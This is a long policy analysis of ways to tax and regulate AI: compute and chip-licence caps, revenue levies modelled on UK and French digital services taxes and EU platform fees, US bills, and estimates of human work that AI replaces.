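The closest published proposal to a power limit is in *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. He called for a cap on training and a hard cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on running an AI system, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the invoice example. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would confine any cluster of more than 16 such chips to monitored facilities. The two figures serve different purposes and differ by a factor of about 6,000, and neither is supported by anything like an auction price.

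*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises objections to regulating agents by the amount of computing they use for inference, and these also apply to a cap on each system. When a method relies partly on chance, running more agents makes it more likely that one will succeed. One agent can also store its results for another to use later, so it isn't clear where a single run ends. A company could keep ten systems below the cap and have them share their work. A cap on the company's total would prevent this, provided officials could find all its chips.

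Other proposals would put the licence inside the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which each chip gets a budget of operations and needs new authorisation once the budget is used up. With a budget of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the chip in the invoice example would last about 12 days at peak speed. The budget is more like prepaid phone credit than a radio licence, because it limits the total number of operations, not their rate. Offline licensing is meant mainly to control large training runs, but a chip that has used up its budget can't run inference either.

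A licensing scheme for AI chips needs a licence the chip can read, a meter and a way to slow the chip down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses Petrie's suggestion to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. Counting cycles would also end arguments about utilisation, but only by treating a poorly used chip the same as a busy one. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent. But research on licences for AI chips is at an early stage, and someone with enough resources might alter the chip's built-in software or forge a licence.

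*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that if a chip needs a current licence even for general use, the licence amounts to a remote off-switch. Rules that apply equally to every chip make it hard for an authority to single out one company, but it could do so by declining to renew that company's licence. When a radio regulator revokes a licence, the mast keeps working until someone turns it off, so the holder has time to go to court. A hospital's chips, however, would stop on the licence's expiry date, even if renewal was refused by mistake.

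## Revenue, and what digital services taxes show

A tax on revenue doesn't require metering chips, registering agents or defining a token in law. Companies already record their sales, auditors check the totals, and every customer has a copy of the invoice. At a 3% rate, a provider with $100 million in sales owes $3 million, whether it runs one large model or fifty small ones.

Revenue is also harder to shrink on paper than profit. A company can lower its profit by paying a foreign subsidiary for the use of a brand name, but that payment leaves its sales unchanged. But a lot of AI reaches users without a sale, or as part of a sale of something else.

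### AI without a separate price

Suppose a company sells an accounting package for $22 a month, then adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $30. It could count the $8 increase as AI revenue. If it also sells the assistant alone for $20, it could instead divide the $30 in proportion to the separate prices of $22 and $20, which attributes $14.29 to the assistant. Accounting standards generally require the second method when a contract contains distinct products. But a company that never sells the assistant alone has to estimate its price, or may argue that the assistant is only a feature of the package and has no revenue of its own.

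A free chatbot with no advertising brings in no revenue, and neither does a model that a bank runs for its own staff. A 3% revenue tax raises $300 when a firm pays a hosting company $10,000 to run an open-weight model, but nothing when the firm does the same work with the same model on its own machines. When one part of a company sells AI to another, there is an invoice, but the company chooses the price.

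### How the levy piles up

The bookkeeping job involves a chain of three sellers. Suppose the cloud company charges the provider $100, the provider charges the bookkeeping firm $200, and the firm charges its client $400. A 3% levy on every sale would collect $3, $6 and $12, or $21 in total. If one company owned the data centre, the model and the bookkeeping business, it would make only the $400 sale and pay $12.

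The difference grows a little if the sellers pass the levy on, because later sellers then pay it on prices that include the earlier levies. If all three raise their prices enough to keep the same income after tax, the client pays about $422, compared with $412 from the single company. The separate firms could therefore save money by merging, even if the work stayed the same. This is the distortion of production that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about, and it favours companies that already own every stage.

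A government can avoid the piling-up in several ways, each at 3%:

| What the levy applies to | Cloud company | Provider | Bookkeeping firm | Total | One integrated company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sale | $3 | $6 | $12 | $21 | $12 |
| Each sale, less purchases already taxed | $3 | $3 | $6 | $12 | $12 |
| The last sale only | $0 | $0 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| The provider's sale only | $0 | $6 | $0 | $6 | $6, on an estimated price |

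The second row shows how a value-added tax works. It treats separate and integrated companies alike, but half of the total comes from the bookkeeping firm's own contribution, which is mostly staff and office rent. A levy meant for AI would work better if it applied only to the provider's sale. But the integrated company never makes that sale, so officials would have to estimate a price for it.

### Britain's digital services tax

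Governments have taxed the revenue of a few large technology companies for several years. International rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, but a search engine can earn a lot from a country where it has hardly any staff. Digital services taxes are meant to get around this limit. Britain introduced one in April 2020, and the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) reviews its first five years.

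The tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. It covers only groups with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from Britain. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt, so a group just above the British threshold owes little. If it earns £26 million in Britain, it owes £20,000. Crossing the worldwide threshold can increase the tax sharply. A group with £100 million in British revenue owes nothing if its worldwide revenue from these services is £499 million, but £1.5 million if it is £501 million.

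For a marketplace, the tax applies to the commission, not the price of the goods. If a trader sells a £100 lamp and the marketplace keeps £15, the tax is 30p. Integration lowers the bill here too, because the tax doesn't cover a retailer's direct sales. A marketplace that sells a lamp from its own stock pays no tax on the sale.

The location of the user decides which revenue is British. A group can judge the location from information it already has, such as a delivery address, and may make reasonable adjustments. A levy on AI could use the same test to cover services that run on chips abroad, which electricity levies can't do. If the bookkeeping firm is in Leeds, the provider's revenue from it would count as British even if the chips are in Canada. The test would work less well when a provider sells to an American software company whose own customers are in Leeds, because the provider may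 never learn where they are. Marketplaces already have a similar problem, and the UK government says that its tax authority, HMRC, has had to clarify how to identify British users in transactions with several layers.

Companies with low margins can choose an alternative charge, equal to 80% of their operating margin multiplied by their taxable revenue. This is lower than the standard charge when the margin is below 2.5%. On £100 million of taxable revenue, a service with a 1% margin pays £800,000 instead of £2 million, and a service that makes a loss pays nothing. The relief is sensible for a struggling marketplace, but the same relief in an AI revenue tax would exempt unprofitable AI companies and so remove Ramzanali's main reason for taxing revenue.

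The tax has raised more than expected. The government forecast £275 million for 2021–22 and collected £380 million, and receipts reached £808 million by 2024–25. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) reports £944 million for 2025–26, which implies at least £47 billion in taxable revenue. Only 32 companies paid, up from 28 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026).

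HMRC spent £6.3 million on setting the tax up, and says it has found no avoidance or fraud, only mistakes and disagreements about the law. HMRC is judging its own work, but the finding is plausible because there are few enough payers for it to deal with each one individually, and a large omission would be hard to overlook. The finding is weaker evidence for taxing AI revenue, because marketplaces and search engines mostly earn commissions and advertising fees, which they invoice separately. They seldom have to decide what share of a $30 subscription came from one feature.

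### France's version

France has taxed digital services at 3% since 2019. The tax covers marketplaces and similar platforms, targeted advertising, and sales of user data for advertising. The thresholds are €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. The tax has no alternative charge for low margins.

The larger difference is that Britain counts the revenue a company earned from British users, while France multiplies the company's worldwide revenue from a taxable service by the French share of users or, for some marketplaces, of transactions. Suppose a social network has 100 million users, 10 million of them in France, and worldwide advertising revenue of €2 billion, of which €300 million comes from advertisements shown in France. The French method taxes 10% of the €2 billion, or €200 million, which at a rate of 3% yields €6 million. Taxing the revenue from advertisements shown in France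 at the same rate would yield €9 million.

The French method treats every user as equally valuable, which is rarely true of advertising and would be even less true of AI. A student who asks one question a month and a company that runs a thousand agents could each count as one user. But with this method, officials don't have to trace individual sales.

CCIA (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, puts French receipts in 2024 at $866 million. It describes Britain's £944 million as nearly 10% more, but it seems to have compared pounds with dollars. In dollars, the British total was about 50% more.

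### Who bore the cost

The companies that pay a digital services tax don't necessarily bear its cost. After Britain introduced its tax, Google added a 2% fee for advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised the fees it charged sellers by 2%. A seller who had paid Amazon £15 on a sale now paid £15.30, and the extra 30p covered almost all of the 30.6p Amazon owed in tax. The UK government acknowledges that some companies have passed on part of the cost, and that this could be worse where the tax applies at several points in a supply chain with no relief. In response, it kept the rate low and the list of taxed services short.

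In 2019, Deloitte's French tax firm forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the cost of France's digital services tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large technology companies 5%. CCIA, which opposed the tax, commissioned the forecast, but the new fees also suggest that platforms pass costs on to their users.

The UK government also notes that the services kept growing. The share of people using online marketplaces rose from 81% in 2019 to 90% in 2024, and the online advertising market passed £35 billion. It concedes that this growth doesn't show what effect the tax had, since the pandemic alone would have moved a lot of shopping online.

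An AI provider could pass the levy on to its customers as a line on the bill just as easily as Google did. That would suit a levy meant to put a price on harm, but a levy meant to take a share of the AI companies' gains would fail if the bookkeeping firm paid it.

### Retaliation and repeal

The thresholds caused more trouble abroad than the unit did. A rule that starts at £500 million in worldwide revenue applies to companies of any nationality, but most of those above the threshold were American. The United States found France's tax discriminatory in 2019 and announced a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but suspended the tariff before it took effect. It made a similar finding against Britain in January 2021, and CCIA says American opposition remains strong.

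Digital services taxes were supposed to be temporary while countries negotiated a treaty that would let them tax part of the largest multinationals' profits according to where users are. TaxWatch, a British research group, reports that in early 2025 the United States said it would leave the agreement and renewed its threats of tariffs.

Some governments gave way. India ended its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. Canada's 3% tax applied retroactively from 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The talks resumed, but the concession gave Canada little security, because Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement.

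Other countries have kept their digital services taxes. TaxWatch counts around 30 countries besides Britain that introduced one over the past decade. Britain still collects its tax, which it still describes as an interim measure, and Bloomberg Tax called it a flash point in trade relations in May 2026. The companies with the most AI revenue are also mostly American, so a European levy on AI revenue with a high threshold would probably meet the same objection, though an American levy wouldn't face it at home.

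### A bill shared out by number of users

The European Union charges large platforms differently, through a fee that covers the cost of supervising them. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides that cost among the services in proportion to their users, adjusting for any that joined partway through the year.

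Suppose three services with 50, 100 and 150 million users split a €6 million bill in proportion to their users. They pay €1 million, €2 million and €3 million. If all three overstate their users by a fifth, their fees don't change. If only the largest understates its users, reporting 120 million, its fee falls to €2.67 million and the other two make up the difference. Errors in the count therefore don't affect fees as long as every count is too high or every count is too low by the same percentage.

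The Commission did not use the companies' own user figures for the 2023 fee, broadly because the companies had counted users by different methods and some wanted their figures kept confidential. Instead, it bought estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every company. TikTok and Meta sued the Commission over the fee.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted most of the Commission's reasoning about measurement. It agreed that the law allowed a common method and that fairness between companies was a good reason to have one. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The court held that the method of counting users was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act. This is a kind of regulation on which the Commission must consult national experts,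 and which the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court rejected the Commission's objection that it would then have to keep updating the regulation as methods improved, and annulled TikTok's fee decision on the same day as Meta's.

The companies didn't get their money back, because the court kept the fees in force until the Commission adopted a proper method, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. Both rulings are under appeal, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases over the fees, brought by companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando. The procedural dispute has therefore left the counting method unsettled for years. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, reports that this also worries smaller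 services, which can't be sure whether they have reached 45 million users.

The Commission levied only €54.8 million in 2025, on 24 services. It also has to account for what it spends. Supervision in 2025 cost €15.7 million less than forecast, so the Commission will take the surplus into account in its estimate for 2027. A revenue tax has no such correction because it isn't tied to a cost.

The fee now matters for AI. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, based on its 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). That figure presumably leaves out people who use OpenAI's models inside other companies' software. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

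OpenAI may still pay no fee. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so the fee depends on whether the company made a profit or a loss (Insurance Journal, 2025). A company with a loss pays nothing, and the other companies pay its share. Meta had complained about this, but the General Court annulled the decisions without ruling on the complaint. A chatbot with 159 million users could therefore add to the Commission's work while its competitors pay for that work.

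If HMRC also classified ChatGPT as a search engine, its British subscriptions could fall under the 2% tax, though under the alternative charge no tax would be due while ChatGPT lost money.

### American proposals to tax AI revenue

The simplest proposal is a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *Tax the Bots*, Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, calls it a "token tax", though nobody would need to count tokens. Yang thinks the money could help to fund a universal basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year. For a 3% tax to raise that much by itself, AI companies would need more than $100 trillion in revenue, roughly three times the size of the American economy.

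Senator Brian Schatz has planned a variation. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, which would pay for retraining, living stipends and public jobs. Companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable profits. A profitable company that pays $3 million in a deductible tax saves $630,000 in federal corporate tax, so it loses $2.37 million overall. Schatz's tax would cost it the full $3 million. Britain generally lets companies deduct its digital services tax.

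A progressive rate would rise with revenue. Schatz's office gave no rates, but suppose they were 1% on the first $1 billion and 3% above that. A company with $4 billion in revenue would owe $100 million, while four companies with $1 billion each would owe $40 million in total. A progressive rate therefore rewards companies for splitting, whereas piling-up rewards them for merging. The law would need to add up the revenue of companies under common control, or companies could avoid much of the top rate by dividing their revenue among subsidiaries.

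Wyden's tax would apply earlier in the chain, to the gross receipts of data centre operators. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff describe the rate as low single-digit. Like an electricity levy, the tax would also cover uses other than AI, such as email and video. The staff would exclude small local operators and small corporate IT departments. For all but the largest companies, they would also reduce the tax by the share of equipment installed before 2024. An eligible operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay a fifth less tax.

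Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, objects on behalf of the Cato Institute that the tax could exceed an operator's profit. At a 3% rate, an operator with $100 million in receipts and $2.5 million in profit would owe $3 million, or 120% of its profit. If its profit were $30 million, it would owe 10% of its profit. The objection is serious for young companies that borrow heavily to buy chips, but much less so for the largest companies, which the staff expect to pay most of the tax.

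Britain's alternative charge would lower the tax on an operator like the first one. Wyden's deemed minimum can instead raise an operator's tax. If a covered data centre had $100 million in counted costs and officials added a 10% markup, it would owe tax on $110 million even if it had taken in only $90 million. This closes the gap for internal sales, but it also taxes some losses as if they were profits.

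Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate uses its $200 million receipts threshold only to decide which companies have to pay. The government would receive half of each company as newly issued shares, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. If it later gave 10 million new shares to its staff, it would owe the government 10 million more. A company whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its value, and no other proposal here has a larger jump. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so splitting a company into subsidiaries, the easiest way to stay below the threshold, wouldn't work.

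The covered businesses include AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics and large models. A maker of network switches or warehouse robots could qualify without selling any tokens. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) puts the large number of such companies first among the bill's practical problems.

The bill deals with bundling by requiring any company with both AI and other businesses to separate them within 90 days. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the two resulting companies couldn't share directors or officers, and the AI company couldn't own shares in the other or lend to it. Any AI that one supplied to the other would then be sold between unrelated companies at a real price. But Google would have 90 days to decide which company owned its search engine, which is the same problem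 as with the accounting package, on a much larger scale.

### Company size as a trigger for safety duties

California's SB 53 reserves most safety duties for "large" developers among those above its training threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

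As Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out, this is the whole company's revenue, not just that of its AI business. A supermarket chain that trained one very large model would count as a large developer, but a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would not, even if its model were more capable. The condition also lags behind growth, so a developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would have no extra duties until 2028.

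Company-wide revenue avoids disputes about bund, and the affiliate rule stops a rich parent company from staying under the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Revenue is a reasonable measure of which companies can afford compliance staff but a poor measure of danger, for which California uses the training threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose shifting the emphasis entirely from the model to the company. They argue that training compute is becoming hard even to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count a failed run that restarts halfway, or the computing behind a model that learns continuously while people use it. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that falls below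 the threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether the successor is covered.

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a change in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, stay the same after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one at a time.

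A rule about companies would also avoid arguments over whether adjusting a model creates a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in whatever it was building or running.

They suggest a trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, but stress that the number is only an illustration. A spending trigger would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, which California's revenue condition misses. They also expect it to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models.

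A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, and Britain's experience with 32 taxpayers supports it. It is less convincing for measuring the spending itself, because a company such as Google would have to separate advanced AI research from its other research, so the bundling problem would also apply to spending. American companies do have at least one reason not to understate the total, since they can claim a tax credit for research.

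Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to developers who spend far less. A team that copied a leading model's methods for $50 million would be well below the spending threshold. They admit that they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the biggest companies, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and they want society to invest heavily in protecting infrastructure from everyone else. They also allow for a mixed rule in which training one very large model brings the whole company under supervision. This would catch a developer that spends little only if its model crossed the compute threshold, and copying another developer's methods makes it easier to stay below that.

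## Estimates of the human work replaced

A company's revenue or research budget gives little idea of how many people lose work to its models. A levy aimed at lost jobs could try to count that work directly, in hours:

hours replaced = tasks completed × human time per task × share done acceptably × share a person would otherwise have been paid to do

Some methods of gaming other units would not work on estimates of the human hours replaced. A new tokeniser or a faster chip leaves the hours unchanged. So does splitting a job, because 400 invoices at 1.8 minutes each count as 12 hours whether they are processed separately or in one batch.

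Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agents match 1,000 such batches in a year, and 90% of the results are good enough to send to clients. Multiplying the first three factors gives 10,800 hours. The bill then depends on the last factor:

| Share a person would otherwise have been paid to do | Hours replaced | Wages at $25 an hour | Levy at 10% of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,160 | $54,000 | $5,400 |
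| 0.8 | 8,640 | $216,000 | $21,600 |

The two estimates are roughly one full-time job and four. The firm could defend the lower figure by showing that, before it had AI, its staff checked only one batch in five by hand. An inspector could reply that clients now expect a full check, and that without AI the firm would have hired people to keep those clients. The firm's payroll, timesheets and invoices are consistent with both arguments, because they cover only what happened. The answer also depends on price, since a client who pays a few dollars for a full check might never have paid $300 for one.

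Errors in the other factors multiply as well. If each of the first three could be 20% too high or too low, their product could be from about half to 1.7 times the true figure. The formula also omits the work that AI creates. If an employee spends half an hour reviewing each batch, the reviews take 500 hours a year, almost a quarter of the lower estimate.

### Evidence on tasks, time and quality

Economists often start with exposure scores, which rate occupations by how much AI could speed up their tasks. For a 2024 study in *Science*, Eloundou and colleagues took lists of tasks from an American government database of occupations. People and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. The study estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway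 Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the 80% as the share of workers whose jobs include tasks "susceptible to automation", which is a stronger claim, because a task that takes half as long still needs a person to do it.

An exposure score describes an occupation, so bookkeepers get the same score at a firm that has never used AI as at one that constantly runs AI agents. The score multiplied by a firm's headcount would be a perverse tax base, because a firm could avoid the tax on its bookkeepers by dismissing them.

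Usage logs come closer to measuring the first factor, tasks completed. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses its Claude models to sort sampled conversations into the same government list of tasks, without staff reading them. The index also separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of the business traffic sampled from Anthropic's programming interface counted as automation, compared with about half of its chatbot conversations. The January 2026 edition added estimates of how long a person would have needed for the task and whether the model succeeded.

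Those additions cover the first three factors of the formula, but Claude makes the estimates and Anthropic holds the logs. If a tax were based on these estimates, the taxpayer's own product would calculate the bill. "Automation" also doesn't measure wages. It includes both a student who has Claude write an essay and a company that has it do the bookkeeping, even though the student would not have been paid for the essay.

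A firm's old timesheets are probably the best record of how long the work takes people, until the work changes or the people who did it leave. If a firm has no timesheets, officials would have to commission timed trials like those used to calculate METR's time horizons.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional did. The agents attempt 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with the professional's work. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

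If a levy had fixed this factor at 2.5%, then 13 months later it would have counted about a sixteenth of the projects that Fable 5.2 could complete. A single figure for all current models would also be wrong by a factor of two for some of them. The index may be too strict for this purpose, because a customer might accept slightly worse work at a small fraction of the price.

The last factor is 1 for every project in the index because the researchers chose work that someone had already paid a person to do, then gave it to AI. A tax office would have to start from what the AI did and work out whether anyone would have paid a person to do it.

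### Evidence from payrolls

Payroll data can at least show whether employment has fallen in the occupations where AI is most useful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow workers aged 22 to 25. They compared the most exposed occupations with the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, such as the loss of a big client. By 2025, employment in the exposed group had fallen by about 16% relative to the other group. If the less exposed group had grown from 100 workers to 110, for example, the exposed group would have shrunk from 100 to about 92. (Irwin and colleagues describe the finding as a 16% rise in unemployment, but a payroll shows who has a job, not who is looking for one.)

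The relative fall includes young people whom firms never hired, and a count of layoffs would miss them. But AI may not explain all of the fall. Programming is among the most exposed occupations, and software companies cut back when interest rates rose, after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Another 2025 study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys of workers in eleven exposed Danish occupations to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so the effects may be larger now.

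Even a perfect study of this kind would give an average for a group. Congress could use that average to decide whether a levy was necessary, but it would not show a tax inspector that a particular firm would have hired a junior bookkeeper without AI.

### What employers say about layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, reports 54,694 jobs lost in 2025 with AI cited as a factor. That total ran only to the end of November. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) puts the full year at 54,836.

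The number of job cuts attributed to AI has since grown quickly. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports 142,393 such cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, compared with under 5% in the same months of 2025. Yet total cuts fell by 41% over the year, to 692,510, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Either AI's part in layoffs has grown very fast, or employers now name AI where they would once have given another reason. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), written in October when the count was lower, argued that labour data did not support the attributions.

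These figures count planned cuts, and some of the plans are vague. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Those cuts could come at any time over four years and for any mixture of reasons.

Since 2025, New York has asked the same question on an official form, which requires employers giving notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether it is related to AI. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance on what counts.

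The contrast may arise because employers are addressing different audiences. An executive who blames AI for a layoff tells investors that the company is becoming more efficient, which sounds better than saying it is losing customers. When Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Such statements also serve as advertising for companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents and sells agents itself. A government form is not addressed to investors, and a "yes" may bring questions from unions, reporters and lawmakers.

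A tax on job cuts attributed to AI would give employers more reason not to mention AI. At $10,000 per job, the tax would raise about $1.4 billion if it were based on the national announcements for 2026, and nothing if it were based on the New York notices. Employers would presumably soon be as careful about what they tell investors as they are about what they tell New York.

### Taxing layoffs

Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, two legal scholars, proposed a federal automation tax in 2018 that would charge employers when machines replaced their workers. Many American states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they have laid off more people, so records of layoffs exist. The Treasury would use those records and determine which layoffs automation had caused. To avoid the charge, a firm would have to convince the Treasury that a layoff had another cause, such as a lost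 contract. Irwin and colleagues rate an automation levy low on auditability. This seems fair, since the state can count the layoffs but the employer holds most of the evidence about their cause.

Employers could also dismiss people while Congress was still debating the bill. Abbott and Bogenschneider would therefore measure employment from a date before the law took effect. Backdating doesn't help with a firm that stops replacing people who leave, or one that never had any staff.

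They also proposed a design that does reach such firms, a "corporate self-employment tax" based on the ratio of a company's profits to its employees' pay. The Treasury would set a normal ratio for each industry, say 4 for accountants. A firm with $2 million in profit and $1 million in pay would have a ratio of 2 and owe nothing extra, while a rival with the same profit and only $200,000 in pay would have a ratio of 10 and pay the tax. Officials would need only the rival's profit and payroll, which they already have, and nobody would have to prove why it employs so few people.

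The ratio is this simple because it ignores why profits are high relative to payroll. A company that earns its income from an old patent has high profits and few employees, with or without AI. If the first accountancy firm moved $600,000 of its payroll to an agency and its profit stayed the same, its ratio would rise from 2 to 5, though the same people might still be doing the work. A company could also lower its ratio by buying a cleaning business with a large payroll and little profit, without hiring more bookkeepers. An unprofitable AI start-up with no staff would owe nothing.

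South Korea took a simpler approach when it reduced its tax relief for investment in automation, a change often called the first robot tax. The government only had to look at what firms spent on machines. The same approach would miss much of today's automation, because a firm that rents AI by the token buys no machines.

### A salary for the machine

In *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, the Swiss tax lawyer Xavier Oberson (2018) suggested an income tax on the hypothetical salary that robots would earn for equivalent human work. The tax would apply to AI work whether or not anyone had lost a job, and the employer would pay it, at least at first. For one batch of invoices, the employer's share of American payroll taxes on that salary would be more than five times what the firm pays for the AI, and this amount would stay the same if AI became cheaper.

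Under this design, a firm can't lower its tax by avoiding layoffs or by starting without staff. But the design sets the last factor in the formula to 1, which assumes that someone would have been paid for every hour. If the true share for the bookkeeping firm is 0.2, the firm pays tax on five times as much work as it replaced. To pay less, it would have to claim an exemption by showing that nobody would have been paid to do the rest, which raises the same dispute about what would have happened without AI.

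Oberson has since pointed to a Swiss precedent, a tax on the rent that homeowners could have charged for their own homes. (Swiss voters chose to abolish it in September 2025.) An assessor can estimate that rent from similar homes nearby, and a home's size doesn't change from month to month. For AI, the assessor could look up a bookkeeper's wage but would need the firm's help to find out how many hours to multiply it by. Faivre and Cen likewise doubt that anyone could easily measure the "pay" of an AI worker. AI may also lower the wage itself, and if bookkeepers' pay falls by a third, so does the tax on the same amount of AI work.

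Oberson's simpler alternative is a flat-rate tax that approximates the value created by using robots. It would not require an estimate of hours, but it would still require a definition of what counts as one robot, the issue Holtz-Eakin raises.

### A tax on each automated job

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue for a tax on automation even if the government cares only about companies' profits. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then spends less, and that loss is spread across every firm in the sector. Each firm therefore automates more than all of them would choose together. In their model, the tax that corrects this is:

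*τ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*(1 − 1/*N*)

Here *w* is the worker's wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products, *η* is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and *N* is the number of firms. If the wage is $60,000, *λ* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.3, each lost job reduces spending on the sector's products by $21,000. With ten firms, the firm that automates bears $2,100 of that loss, and the tax charges it the other $18,900. A monopolist would owe no tax because it already bears the whole loss.

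In the model, taxing profits instead doesn't change the firm's decision. The tax takes the same percentage whatever the firm chooses, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, though it helps the people who lose their jobs.

Setting the rate requires only sector-wide figures, but the rate is sensitive to them. If displaced workers recover 80% of their pay instead of 30%, the tax in the example falls from $18,900 to $5,400. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the tax would become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because displaced workers have suffered lasting losses in the past.

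The tax base is harder to measure. The basic model assumes that every automated task displaces exactly one worker, so nobody has to estimate that number. A real tax office would have to find out what share of each firm's jobs AI had taken over. The paper suggests mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. These could give grounds for suspicion but might not show why a firm's payroll fell. If payroll shrinks by a fifth while spending on AI doubles, the firm may have automated the work, or it may have lost a client and bought chatbot access for all its staff.

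Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that even an imprecise tax would help, because the damage grows with the square of the excess automation, so the first step towards the right level brings the largest gain. That is a good answer to doubts about the rate, but a weaker one if officials tax the wrong firms. A firm that had lost a client would then pay for automation it hadn't carried out, while a rival that had automated would pay nothing.

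The designs leave different ways out:

| Design | What someone has to prove | Outsource the work | Stop hiring | Start without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on layoffs | Automation caused the layoff | Avoids it if the contractor automates | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Profit-to-pay ratio | Profit and payroll | Can raise the tax | Little help if profit holds up | Avoids it only without a profit |
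| Hypothetical salary | Hours a person would have needed | Passes the tax to the contractor | No help | No help |
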